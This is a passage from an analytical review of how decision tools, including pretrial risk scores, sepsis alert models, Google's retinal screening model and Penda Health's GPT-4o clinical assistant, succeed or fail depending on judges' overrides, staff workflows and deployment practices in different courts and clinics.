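Judges can create a gap between groups by releasing people a tool recommends detaining, as well as by detaining people it recommends releasing. Suppose again that a tool recommends detention for 300 of 1,000 defendants in each of two groups. In court 1, the judge follows every recommendation and detains 30 percent of each group. In court 2, the judge follows every recommendation to release, but also releases 40 percent of the flagged defendants in group A and 10 percent of those in group B. That frees 120 people in group A and 30 in group B, so court 2 detains 18 percent of group A and 27 percent of group B. Both courts use the same tool, but the gap between the groups is zero in court 1 and nine percentage points in court 2.

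Every override in this example favours the defendant. Court 2 detains 450 people and court 1 detains 600, so someone who mainly wants fewer people in jail would prefer court 2, despite the gap.

The detention rates do not show whether the judge in court 2 made good decisions. Perhaps many of the flagged defendants in group A had relatives who would bring them to court, and few in group B did. To judge the decisions, a researcher would need to know how the released defendants behaved and how the detained ones would have behaved if released. Nobody can observe the latter. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, and each study below that judges the quality of decisions has to deal with it.

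### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

The clearest evidence on reliance comes from Dane County, Wisconsin, where researchers randomised whether a judge saw the output of the Public Safety Assessment. The tool uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. A second formula combines the scores with local considerations, such as the county's resources and tolerance for misconduct, to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, which lets the defendant go without depositing money. Two counties could therefore get different recommendations from identical scores.

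*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases from a trial in which the same judge decided the cases in both arms. The percentages below are calculated from the counts reported in the paper.

| | Judge did not see the recommendation | Judge saw the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision agreed with the tool | 69.9% | 75.5% |
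| Cash bail when the tool recommended cash bail | 43% | 52% |
| Cash bail when the tool recommended a signature bond | 15% | 11% |
| Cash bail overall | 25.2% | 25.6% |

The judge reached the same answer as the tool in about 70 percent of cases without seeing its recommendation, and seeing it added only 5.6 percentage points of agreement, with a standard error of 2.0. Someone who saw only the right-hand column might wrongly conclude that the judge relied heavily on the tool. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that judges who received the recommendations followed them 70 percent of the time, but in the trial's table that is the rate of agreement when the judge had not seen them.

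The tool slightly changed who had to post cash bail but hardly changed how many people did. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in the judge's error rate with and without the tool, for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. They could test this despite the selective labels problem because cases were randomly assigned, so each arm should contain about the same share of people who would offend if released on a signature bond. If fewer of these people appear among those released in one arm, the judge must have set cash bail for more of them in that arm.

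An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), reported tentative signs that the judge responded differently to men and women. The tool seemed to prevent some unnecessarily harsh decisions for women at every level of risk, while making the judge stricter with men it rated as risky. Gender is not an input to the tool, so any such difference would have come from how the judge used it. However, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the trial's published results show that the tool had no significant effect on errors, and this holds across gender and race.

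### New advice from an old score in Kentucky

Kentucky has used a pretrial risk score since 1976. In the version in force in early 2011, a defendant could score from 0 to 24 points, including 7 for a new charge while another case was pending. Judges saw only whether the total meant low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended that they set no money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The score stayed the same, so any change in decisions came from the new recommendation.

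Before the law, judges had plenty of room to set money bail less often. *Who decides?* (McKay 2025) reports that 90 percent of cases in the preceding months were low or moderate risk, but judges waived money bail in only 32 percent of them.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared defendants just below the cut-off for high risk, who received a recommendation after the law took effect, with those just above it, who did not. The cut-off already made some difference before the law, so Albright subtracted the earlier difference from the later one. The recommendation raised the share of these borderline defendants who avoided money bail by 7.6 percentage points, from a base of 16 percent. Across all low- and moderate-risk cases, the increase was 10 to 15 points.

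The law also required judges to consider the risk level. Some may previously have ignored it, so part of the effect could come from the score itself. Albright estimated that judges had already consulted the level in about 81 percent of cases, and adjusting for this reduced the effect for borderline cases to 6.2 points. In another version of the paper, Albright estimates a relative increase of 30 to 40 percent for these cases, rather than about 50 percent.

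Judges also followed the recommendation when it gave them no new information. Among people arrested for a misdemeanour who had a score of zero, the share who avoided money bail rose by 14 or 15 points, from 66 percent. Judges could already see that these defendants were low risk. Albright's explanation is that, after June 2011, a judge who released the wrong person could put some of the blame on the legislature. This mattered because the judges are elected, and the public can see when someone they release commits a crime, but nobody finds out when they jail someone who would have behaved well.

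The results fit that explanation but do not prove it, since judges may have complied simply because the legislature had stated what it wanted. In either case, the wording and authority of the advice affected decisions separately from the accuracy of the prediction, so a county that adopts the score without the law should not expect Kentucky's results.

### Why the effect differed by race

The recommendation increased the share of defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points among white defendants and 9.4 points among Black defendants. Before the law, low- and moderate-risk defendants of both races had received similar treatment. Afterwards, white defendants in those categories were 10 points more likely than Black defendants to avoid money bail, although the recommendation was the same for both.

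Most of this difference came from variation between judges, though the pattern resembles that of the judge in court 2. When Albright's analysis let the response to the law vary by judge, the racial difference shrank by 75 percent and was no longer statistically significant. Judges with a larger share of Black defendants had responded less to the recommendation for defendants of every race. Their response was about 4 points smaller for every 10-point increase in that share.

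Suppose that in the two-court example, one judge now releases 40 percent of flagged defendants, the other releases 10 percent, and neither considers group. If everyone in group A comes before the lenient judge and everyone in group B before the strict one, the state again detains 18 percent of group A and 27 percent of group B, although an investigation of either judge would find equal treatment.

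In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5 percent of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share exceeds 30 percent, so differences between judges easily produce racial differences in outcomes. The reason the judges differed is less clear. Albright suggests that they may have expected less political protection in more racially mixed places, but the link between a judge's response and the racial mix of defendants was no longer statistically significant once the analysis controlled for whether the county was rural.

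A systematic review of 21 articles, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise, found little evidence that risk tools affect racial groups differently, though the reviewers complained of a shortage of good studies. This finding and Albright's result could both be true, because a study within one courthouse could find no disparity even if the statewide gap had grown.

### Kentucky, Virginia and Texas compared

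Releases in Kentucky did not rise as much as money bail fell. Stevenson and Doleac (2018) report that the release rate rose by about 4 percentage points, whereas full compliance with the recommendations would have raised it by 37. One likely reason the 4-point rise differs from Albright's figure is that many people who would have had to post money bail could have paid it, so dropping the requirement saved them money but did not change whether they went home.

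Virginia gave judges a risk score at sentencing, partly to divert low-risk people from prison. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the score but often departed systematically from the recommendations. They detected no gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. In an earlier version of the paper, they found that sentences became longer for people with higher scores and shorter for people with lower scores.

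According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, a defendant's age, marital status, employment and race all predicted when judges in Virginia would depart from the tool's advice. The first three were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool advised, while Black defendants tended to receive longer ones. They suspect that the longer sentences reflect bias against an out-group. Judges might have considered the other characteristics for a purpose that the tool ignored. For example, some people think young offenders are less to blame, even if their youth makes them more likely to reoffend.

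*Judging Risk* reports that use of the tool varied widely among Virginia's judges and that a survey found them divided over whether risk assessment belongs in sentencing at all. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) cites interviews and observations from other courts, where staff also held mixed opinions of risk scores and some used them in pretrial hearings much more than others.

The results were different in a large Texas county. In *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes*, Sloan, Naufal and Caspers (2018) compared defendants booked just before and just after the county adopted a risk score. They found that more defendants were released without paying and fewer stayed in jail before trial, mostly because of changes for poor defendants. Violent reoffending did not rise, though there were some signs of a small increase in non-violent offences.

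These studies conflict on whether risk scores reduce detention, but they conflict less if each is read as a measurement of one court system's response. The courts used different tools at different stages of a case, and the advice attached to the score and the legal weight of that advice also differed. Nobody has put the same tool, with the same instructions, into several randomly chosen courts, so how much of the variation comes from the judges is unknown.

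Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had modest effects on courts at most, and that judges show little sign of over-reliance. Their first conclusion fits most of the evidence, although the effects Albright found on bail are not small. The second is harder to establish from averages. A judge who follows the tool when it is wrong and ignores it when it is right may have a low overall rate of agreement with it and still suffer from automation bias in the cases that matter. In addition, almost all the good studies come from the United States.

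### When overrides correct a model's errors

Overrides hinder portability because they make outcomes harder to predict. They may still benefit defendants and the public if judges have relevant information that the tool doesn't use.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) compared judges in a large mid-Atlantic city with the pretrial risk tool the city had long used, matching the tool's release rate to each judge's. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, for example, they compared that judge with a policy of releasing the 80 percent with the lowest scores. Because the release rates matched, a judge would do worse than the tool only by releasing the wrong people, not merely by being more lenient.

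The comparison requires an estimate of how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The city assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient judges released many defendants similar to those stricter judges detained. The researchers based their estimate on how those released defendants behaved, and extrapolated from it for the kinds of defendants whom even lenient judges almost always detained.

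On average, judges' overrides of the tool raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. When they overrode it, 90 percent of the judges did worse than the tool and 10 percent did better. Almost 70 percent did no better than if they had chosen at random.

The successful judges resembled the others in demographics, political affiliation and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They overrode the tool about as often as the others did, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the tool lacked. The less successful judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk. They also became more likely to detain low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence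 while on release.

In the Wisconsin trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the tool automatically would have produced more errors in predicting missed court dates and new violent crimes than the judge made, with or without the tool's help. Replacing the judge with a large language model also gave worse results.

Part of this conflict comes from how the two teams measured performance. The Wisconsin tool recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, while the judge imposed it in about 25 percent. Ben-Michael and colleagues counted each unnecessary demand for cash as an error, which put a tool with a strict cut-off at a disadvantage. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate fixed, which removes the effect of the cut-off and tests only how well the tool ranks defendants. The Wisconsin tool might have done better on that test. The Dane County judge might also have belonged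 to the successful 10 percent, since a trial with one judge cannot show how a typical judge would do.

Similar disagreements occur outside the courts. Angelova and colleagues cite a study in which hiring managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse employees. In another study they cite, doctors and their close relatives followed guidelines on medicines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew more. People may ignore advice because of expertise or error, and the override rate does not distinguish between the two.

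### Measuring, training and constraining people

One reply to the framing trap is that developers could engineer how people respond to a tool. They could measure those responses, train people to respond better, or limit people's freedom to depart from its output.

The Dane County trial showed that a tool's influence can be measured even when a judge makes every decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues offer a method for using such data to decide which cases should come with a recommendation. But such measurements can go out of date. In Virginia, judges appeared to use the scores less over the years, so an early measurement would have overstated the tool's later influence.

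Measuring fairness takes even more data, because it requires a separate estimate for each group. Women who were not white made up 8 percent of the Wisconsin cases, or about 150 people, and the judge received a recommendation for roughly half of them. With so few cases, a court would struggle to detect any difference that wasn't very large, and most courts that buy a tool will never run a trial.

There is less evidence about training. When Angelova and colleagues surveyed the judges in their study, the less successful ones attached far more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the successful ones paid more attention to mental health, drug problems and whether a defendant could afford bail. The researchers suggest teaching judges to concentrate on such relevant information, which is reasonable, but they did not test the idea. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give the number of judges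 in the study as 62, so the successful group was only about six people. The traits they share may not be the reason they are good at the job, and other judges may not be able to learn those traits in a course.

Requiring people to follow a model's output would improve portability the most. If judges had to follow every recommendation, each court would detain people at the rate the tool recommended. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating release decisions would substantially reduce misconduct in the city they studied. In Virginia, a simulation by Stevenson and Doleac suggests that strict adherence would have shortened sentences and put fewer people in prison, but slightly increased reoffending. The reoffending estimate assumes that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, which may be wrong if judges had good reasons for imprisoning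 them.

In Dane County, the same policy would have replaced the judge's decisions with worse ones, at least by the measure used there. A binding rule brings a tool's mistakes as well as its consistency into each new court, and it removes the people who might have noticed the mistakes. Angelova and colleagues suggest a compromise in which oversight rules vary with the decision-maker's skill, so that the best judges could override the tool and the weakest could not. A court would first need a long record of local decisions and their results to assess each judge's skill.

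## How workflows and staff make a model work or fail

A judge at a bail hearing usually has the risk score, so research on courts can focus on what the judge does with it. In hospitals and welfare agencies, a prediction often passes through several people before anyone acts. Staff have to enter the data in time, and the result has to reach someone who can respond.

Small losses at each step between data entry and a clinician's response can add up. In an invented example, a model would flag 60 of every 100 patients with sepsis if it had complete data. At one hospital, staff enter the data in time for 50 of those 60, an alert reaches a clinician in 35 cases, and the clinician acts in 21. At another hospital, the figures are 57, 54 and 48. A test on the completed records would show the model catching 60 percent of cases at both hospitals, but the model would lead to action for more than twice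 as many patients at the second.

### From data entry to action

Reinmund and colleagues identified their eleven mismatches between tools and care work partly at an English social welfare organisation that used machine learning in a programme to prevent falls among older people. The last column of the table restates each challenge as something an organisation has to supply.

| Stage | Challenge | What the organisation has to supply |
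|---|---|---|
| Gathering data | Data inconsistencies | Stable units, formats and equipment |
| | Poor environmental conditions | Rooms and lighting that suit the tool |
| | Data restrictions | Lawful and ethical access to the inputs |
| Interpreting the output | Hidden predictors | Staff who can weigh what the tool leaves out |
| | Mismatched objectives | A prediction that fits the decision |
| | Decision point disconnect | A way for the output to reach the decision-maker in time |
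| Starting an action | Insufficient causal information | Another guide to which intervention will help |
| | Value conflicts | A way to settle disputes, such as when staff may disagree with the tool |
| Several stages | Disrupted workflows | New routines for communication |
| | Limited understanding | Training and information about how the tool works |
| | Additional labour | Staff time for the new tasks |

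A hospital can disrupt a model without changing its software. In one study that Reinmund and colleagues reviewed, a hospital changed the sensitivity of its troponin test, which helps doctors detect heart damage, while introducing a model to warn of deteriorating patients. The test results then no longer matched the scale the model was built for. To prevent this, the laboratory has to know that a model depends on its results, and somebody has to be responsible for reporting any change.

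A correct output is useless if it doesn't reach the person making the decision. In one study, a tool produced medical histories for doctors, but the doctors rarely received them because overworked nurses had no time to print and deliver them. Testing the histories' accuracy would not have revealed this problem.

A model may predict something other than what staff need to know. Child welfare caseworkers may need to know whether a child is in immediate danger, while their tool predicts the long-term risk that someone will refer the family again. A caseworker may therefore disregard a low score without disagreeing with the prediction. This makes overrides harder to interpret, because a study that compares caseworkers' decisions with later referrals would count some sensible overrides as errors.

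Staff may also want advice that a prediction cannot give. In the falls programme, people tried to work out which services to recommend from the features that most influenced the model's output. But some features that predict well, such as age, cannot be changed.

The framework works well as a checklist for inspecting a new site. It does not show how often each problem occurs or how much harm it does, so a manager could not use it to predict which problems will turn up there.

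### Designers, technology and users

Reinmund and colleagues object to blaming only designers or only technology, because each explanation omits the causes given in the other. Both explanations also place the problem in design and leave out how a tool's users help create the mismatch.

Their alternative describes three processes. In the first, managers and developers negotiate what the tool will do. If the people with the most authority are far from the patients, they may choose to predict long-term costs when frontline staff need help with today's decisions. The second is the struggle with technical limits, such as the difficulty of representing a complex social situation in numbers. The third begins once the tool is in use and staff depart from what its designers planned for them. They may rely on visual cues that the model lacks or work around an inconvenient step.

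The criticism of designer-focused accounts is a little too broad, since the ripple effect trap that Selbst and colleagues describe is about how people react to a tool, although they present it as something designers failed to foresee. The alternative account makes it easier to ask what a hospital or its staff could change after the designers have finished. Reinmund and colleagues call their account of the three processes provisional, and a case from Thailand is a good test of it.

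### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and eventually cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. Thai nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to specialists, and a result could take up to ten weeks, according to Engadget's *Google admits its diabetic blindness AI fell short in real-life tests*. A Google model was 90 percent accurate in the laboratory and could produce a result in ten minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, studied the model's use in eleven clinics by observing and interviewing nurses. Their visits to the clinics continued for eight months, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*.

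The model rejected many of the photographs. Its developers had trained it on high-quality images, while the nurses often had to photograph dozens of patients quickly in poor light. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* reports that problems with internet connections also delayed screening and sometimes forced clinics to reschedule appointments. Under the study's original rules, any patient whose photograph the model could not grade was automatically referred to an eye doctor, so someone with healthy eyes could lose a day's pay making an unnecessary trip.

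*AI in the "Real World"* (2020), a commentary on the study, blames a poor understanding of how the clinics worked and argues that talking to nurses and patients before deployment would have prevented the oversights. A visit would certainly have revealed the dim lighting. An engineer might blame the model for failing to read a dim photograph. Neither explanation covers the referral rule, which made patients travel when their photographs were unreadable.

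The research team then changed that rule so that eye specialists reviewed the ungradable photographs together with the patient's medical records before anyone made a referral. Google says this reduced unnecessary travel, missed work and anxiety. The team did not change the model or the rooms, but the new rule took more of the specialists' time, which was already scarce.

A highly accurate model can still run into difficulties of this kind. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* tested a deep-learning system on 7,651 patients in Thailand's national screening programme between December 2018 and March 2020. The system was 94.7 percent accurate at identifying sight-threatening disease. Regional specialists checked every image as a safety measure, so the study did not show how patients would fare without them. Google now says its model has supported more than 600,000 screenings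 worldwide, which shows that clinics can fit it into their work but not how many patients kept their sight as a result.

### Two hospitals with the same scanner

New equipment can also unsettle who gives orders to whom. In the classic study of this, from 1986, the sociologist Stephen Barley described how two Massachusetts hospitals, which he called Suburban and Urban, began to use CT scanners. These machines combine X-rays into cross-sections of the body. *A Dynamic Theory of Expertise and Occupational Boundaries in New Technology Implementation* (Black, Carlile and Repenning, 2004) retells the study in detail. At both hospitals, technologists operated the scanner and radiologists, who are doctors, interpreted the images.

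Suburban started with a radiologist who knew CT scanning and four technologists, two of whom also knew it. They soon began to solve problems together, and the radiologist gave the technologists more freedom as they proved themselves. In the fourth week, five radiologists with no CT experience started taking turns in the unit. The technologists, who now knew more than their superiors, taught them discreetly and sometimes even interpreted scans for them. The new radiologists were embarrassed and afraid of making a serious mistake, and some blamed the technologists for faults in the machine. Eventually these radiologists retreated to their office and left the technologists to make the routine decisions.

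Urban had two radiologists who knew about CT and eight technologists who were new to it. The doctors gave orders without explaining them, contradicted themselves and took over the controls. The technologists could see no logic in the orders, so they kept asking what to do, which convinced the doctors that they were not trying to learn. When the doctors stayed away to encourage independence, the technologists followed them to their office with questions and got derisive answers. Relations improved after the hospital transferred four technologists and brought in radiologists who were new to CT. These radiologists were much more willing to ask for help than those at Suburban, and they and the technologists began to work out procedures together. Even so, doctors kept more control at Urban than at Suburban throughout the 37 weeks of the study.

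So the arrival of inexperienced doctors ended cooperation at Suburban but helped start it at Urban. Black and colleagues explain this difference by relative expertise. In a computer simulation they built from Barley's observations, the benefits of a new technology came fastest when doctors and technologists were similarly skilled at operating it. The explanation is plausible, but the simulation cannot test it independently because it uses the same two hospitals that the theory is meant to explain.

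*Same technology, different outcome?* (Hunter, 2010) describes the two radiology departments as similarly composed, but half of the first technologists on Suburban's scanning team had used CT before, while none of Urban's had. The study is therefore weak evidence that identical organisations will respond differently to the same machine, and better evidence that small differences in what staff know can have large effects. A hospital buying an AI tool can apply this by finding out in advance which of its staff understand the tool and whether they outrank those who don't.

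### The nurses who made Sepsis Watch work

Duke University Hospital faced a similar problem of rank when it introduced Sepsis Watch. An earlier warning system had sent pop-ups straight to frontline staff. It produced more than 100 a day for some high-risk patients, and staff cancelled 86 percent of the notifications. The hospital wanted to avoid a repeat. Its doctors also thought most failures in treating sepsis came from poor follow-up rather than missed detection. Federal guidelines call for dozens of steps in the six hours after detection.

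*The Human Body is a Black Box* (Sendak, Futoma and colleagues, 2020) describes the arrangement Duke chose. The model updates each emergency patient's risk every hour. A nurse from the rapid response team, which helps with deteriorating patients throughout the hospital, checks the results on an iPad. If a patient's risk is above 60 percent or the patient already meets the criteria for sepsis, the nurse phones the emergency doctor in charge. The doctor decides whether to treat, and the nurse then uses the app to check that staff complete each step.

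PS News (2023) explains that emergency doctors had no time to watch another app, so the job went to nurses. A nurse then had to ring a doctor about the doctor's own patient. The nurse was not allowed to diagnose, and could not explain the score because the developers had not tried to make the model explainable. Only about one in five high-risk warnings was correct. In the first weeks, some doctors did not know about the project.

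The nurses found ways to make these calls acceptable. They began to read the patient's full record before phoning so they could answer questions, a step the designers had not planned. According to Data & Society's *Disruption and Repair*, they also used what they knew about the team's schedules. Over time, they became skilled at assessing sepsis remotely, although nurses normally assess patients in person.

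Madeleine Clare Elish and Elizabeth Anne Watkins use the term "repair work" for the often unrecorded effort by which staff fit a new tool into existing relations and routines. Their report on Sepsis Watch describes how the tool disrupted the hospital's social order, which people had to repair before the tool could do its job. Data & Society, the research institute that published the report, says nurses did most of this work, including the emotional labour of dealing with doctors, and that such work is often hidden and undervalued.

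Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues report in *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* that an innovation group at Duke spent more than two years preparing the launch of a sepsis model with partners across the organisation. The hospital created a full-time post to work with frontline staff, and a committee of senior doctors, nurses and managers met every month to deal with problems.

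This research is convincing about what the nurses did. It is based on 27 interviews and more than 30 hours of observation by an anthropologist with independent funding, though she wrote *The Human Body is a Black Box* with the tool's developers. It does not establish how much the nurses' efforts improved patients' health, because the team was still running a trial of the tool's effects and there was no comparison hospital where nobody did the repair work. The Duke case supports, but does not prove, Elish's prediction in *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* that projects will fail if all the resources go to the technology.

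Staff do not always succeed in repairing a system. Ruckenstein's *The Darker Qualities of Repair* examines what happened after Apotti, a Finnish platform for managing health data, was introduced. Doctors kept correcting entries and devising fixes, but the disruption to their work persisted. Apotti is not a predictive model, but the case is a reason not to assume that capable staff will eventually make any system work.

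Another hospital that adopts the software has to supply the repair work itself. Sepsis Watch's accuracy held up well at Summa Health in Ohio, but staff there never received its alerts, so the test could not show whether Summa's nurses had time to call doctors or whether the doctors would listen to them.

### Moving the alerts in Colorado

UCHealth, a hospital group in Colorado, used Epic's sepsis model along with other tools. It changed who received the alerts after a three-month pilot did not help staff catch sepsis any earlier, The Colorado Sun reported in 2023. Doctors and nurses said they were fully occupied with patients who were already sick and found it hard to think about someone who might become sick in 12 hours.

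The alerts also came at bad times. Some nurses were so busy that they wrote patients' vital signs on their arms and entered them at the end of the shift, which set off a burst of alerts. By then, a warning based on a morning temperature could be hours late.

UCHealth's managers did not want to miss cases, so they sent the alerts to a remote centre instead of raising the alert threshold. Intensive-care nurses work there around the clock, each watching the data of up to 500 patients. When an alert arrives, a nurse checks the patient's record, can look into the room through a camera, and contacts the bedside staff only if the alert seems to need action.

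The centre's chief nursing officer, Amy Hassell, says that staff now identify sepsis more than two hours earlier, and UCHealth estimates that the system saves 375 lives a year. These are the hospital group's own figures, and the newspaper does not explain how UCHealth calculated them. Epic revised its model after 2021, so better software may also have contributed. The pilot's failure is more informative than the estimate of lives saved, since a hospital has little reason to exaggerate a failure.

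Duke and UCHealth independently adopted similar routines, with a nurse between the model and busy bedside staff. This suggests that routines can be portable too, and a hospital that buys a sepsis model might do well to copy the routine as well. But both are large organisations. UCHealth can spread the cost of its centre over many hospitals, while a small independent hospital may have no spare nurse to do the screening.

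CT Lin, UCHealth's chief medical information officer, says that technology is about 20 percent of the work in such a project and reorganising people is the other 80 percent. That is a rule of thumb, but two studies of one tool in Kenya give more rigorous evidence of what reorganisation adds.

### Fewer errors in Nairobi

Penda Health runs a network of private clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and often no senior colleague to consult. Penda's tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit. A green mark means the model found no problem, and a yellow one offers advice that the officer may open. A red alert warns of a serious problem. The officer must acknowledge it before continuing but can ignore the advice.

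*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how much the tool's usefulness depended on details of the clinics' routine. Penda first considered running the tool when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then, the officer had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back, so Penda had the tool run whenever an officer finished a section of the notes. Testers also found that the tool required more medical history than officers could reasonably record, so Penda relaxed the threshold. After the launch, heavy use slowed responses, and engineers had to bring the average wait below three seconds.

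Some of the changes were to staff habits. Officers who wrote their notes after a visit could send a patient to collect medicines before the tool had checked the prescription, so Penda coached them to write their notes during the visit.

The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in early 2025. Penda randomly gave half of the clinicians in each clinic access to the tool. Independent doctors rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had it. In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. The reported figures imply that about 49 percent of visits had a treatment error when clinicians had the tool, compared with about 57 percent when they didn't.

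In the first month, before those results, clinicians received training but no further encouragement, and they left about as many problems unresolved as colleagues who could not see the alerts. Penda then began what Korom and colleagues call active deployment. Respected colleagues in each clinic promoted the tool, managers coached people who ignored it, and clinicians learned how their response to red alerts compared with that of their peers.

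| | First month | After active deployment began |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in diagnostic errors | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Reduction in treatment errors | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |
| Reduction in errors in ordering tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |

In both groups of clinicians, 35 to 40 percent of visits initially ended with an unresolved red alert. That share fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40 percent among those without it.

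Korom and colleagues conclude that active deployment was necessary. Their evidence supports this but is not decisive, because Penda did not randomly choose which clinicians to coach. It had also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month, and the clinicians had gained experience. Any of these could explain part of the improvement. The confidence intervals overlap, and the reduction in errors in ordering tests was slightly larger before the campaign than after it. Encouragement also did not work for everyone, since the clinicians who left the most alerts unresolved got worse again towards the end.

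The doctors also rated written notes, and a tool that flags what is missing from clinicians' notes will improve the notes even when patients receive the same care. In follow-up calls, 3.8 percent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 percent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to value a separate trial.

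### No clear effect on treatment failure

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that trial, which ran in 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing emergency care, and harm from a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription.

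Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95 percent confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but the data are also compatible with a larger reduction or a small increase.

The raw rate of treatment failure was higher with the tool, but the adjusted odds were lower, perhaps partly because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. Kawangware had 329 patients in the AI group and only 24 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at some clinics regardless of the officer, the raw comparison mixes the effect of the clinic with that of the tool. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) refers to a 23 percent decrease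 in treatment failures, which is the adjusted figure. The number of failures was slightly higher in the AI group.

The notes did improve with the tool. A panel of Kenyan family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a better rating were about 70 percent higher for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. Yet the trial found no difference in whether officers prescribed antibiotics correctly or in how they managed high blood pressure and malnutrition. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost to run, though the researchers had not planned this comparison.

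Officers often did not follow the tool's advice. The panel examined 1,000 red alerts and judged 92 percent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 percent of these cases, partly in 57.3 percent, and not at all in 23.2 percent. The panel considered the officer's response justified in only 28.4 percent. The doctors on the panel, who read the notes afterwards, therefore usually thought the tool's advice was better than what officers did with it. But an officer in the room may have known something that was not in the notes, such as that the patient could not afford a test.

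### How the two Kenyan studies fit together

The two results can be reconciled because the studies measured different things. In 2025, reviewers found a treatment error in roughly half of visits. In the trial, treatment failed for about one patient in 50. Most errors of the kind reviewers noticed must therefore do no visible harm within two weeks. Even if failures fell by the same 13 percent as treatment errors, the rate would drop only from 2.0 to about 1.7 percent, whereas Agweyu and colleagues designed their trial to detect a fall from 2 to 1 percent. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people.

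After the trial, a large benefit is unlikely, but a modest one remains possible. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

Penda also introduced the tool differently, with no extra incentives or rules to encourage its use during the trial. This may have weakened its effect, as the 2025 study suggests. But the notes improved anyway, which counts against the claim that the tool only helps if clinicians are actively encouraged to use it. Penda's earlier campaign to encourage use may still have had an effect, though. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, in nearly the same clinics, so many of the officers had probably just been through that campaign. Some officers in the control group may even have used the tool a few weeks before and learned from it, which would make the groups more alike. A cleaner test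 of active deployment would give everyone the tool and randomise the coaching.

The 2025 study suggests that the same model can have quite different effects in the same clinics within a few weeks, depending partly on how managers introduce it. A purchaser who reads only that the tool reduces treatment errors by 13 percent would not know about the work that accompanied it.

The trial provides the more direct evidence about differences between places. The estimated effect favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, and the estimated variation between clinics was low. Agweyu and colleagues measured this variation with τ, the standard deviation of the clinics' true effects on the log odds ratio scale. With a pooled odds ratio of 0.76 and a τ of 0.22, about two-thirds of clinics would have odds ratios between 0.61 and 0.95. But the estimate of τ is very imprecise because there were only 196 treatment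 failures, or about 12 per clinic. If τ were 0.67, the top of its plausible range, about two-thirds of clinics would have odds ratios between 0.39 and 1.49, and the tool would help considerably at some clinics and do harm at others.

All 16 clinics also belong to Penda, an urban private network, and share a record system, guidelines and managers. A consistent effect across them would show that the tool can move between branches that one organisation has already standardised. Rural and public clinics differ from Penda's in the conditions that the trial held constant.

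The two research teams' accounts lead to different predictions for such clinics. Agweyu and colleagues note that Penda already audits its care and gives clinicians regular feedback, which leaves less room for improvement, so the tool might do more good in places with fewer resources. Korom and colleagues attribute their success partly to those resources, including the staff who coached clinicians and a data system that let managers follow more than 8,000 model calls a day. A clinic with weaker care has more errors to prevent but fewer people to make the tool work, and only a trial outside Penda could show which matters more.

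## Whether language models behave alike across settings

Penda's AI Consult runs on GPT-4o, a general-purpose language model, whereas Epic and Duke built their sepsis models for a single task. Because a language model can process ordinary text, a clinic can give it written instructions about local conditions without retraining it. If this works well, moving a model between settings could become much easier.

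### The case for general-purpose models

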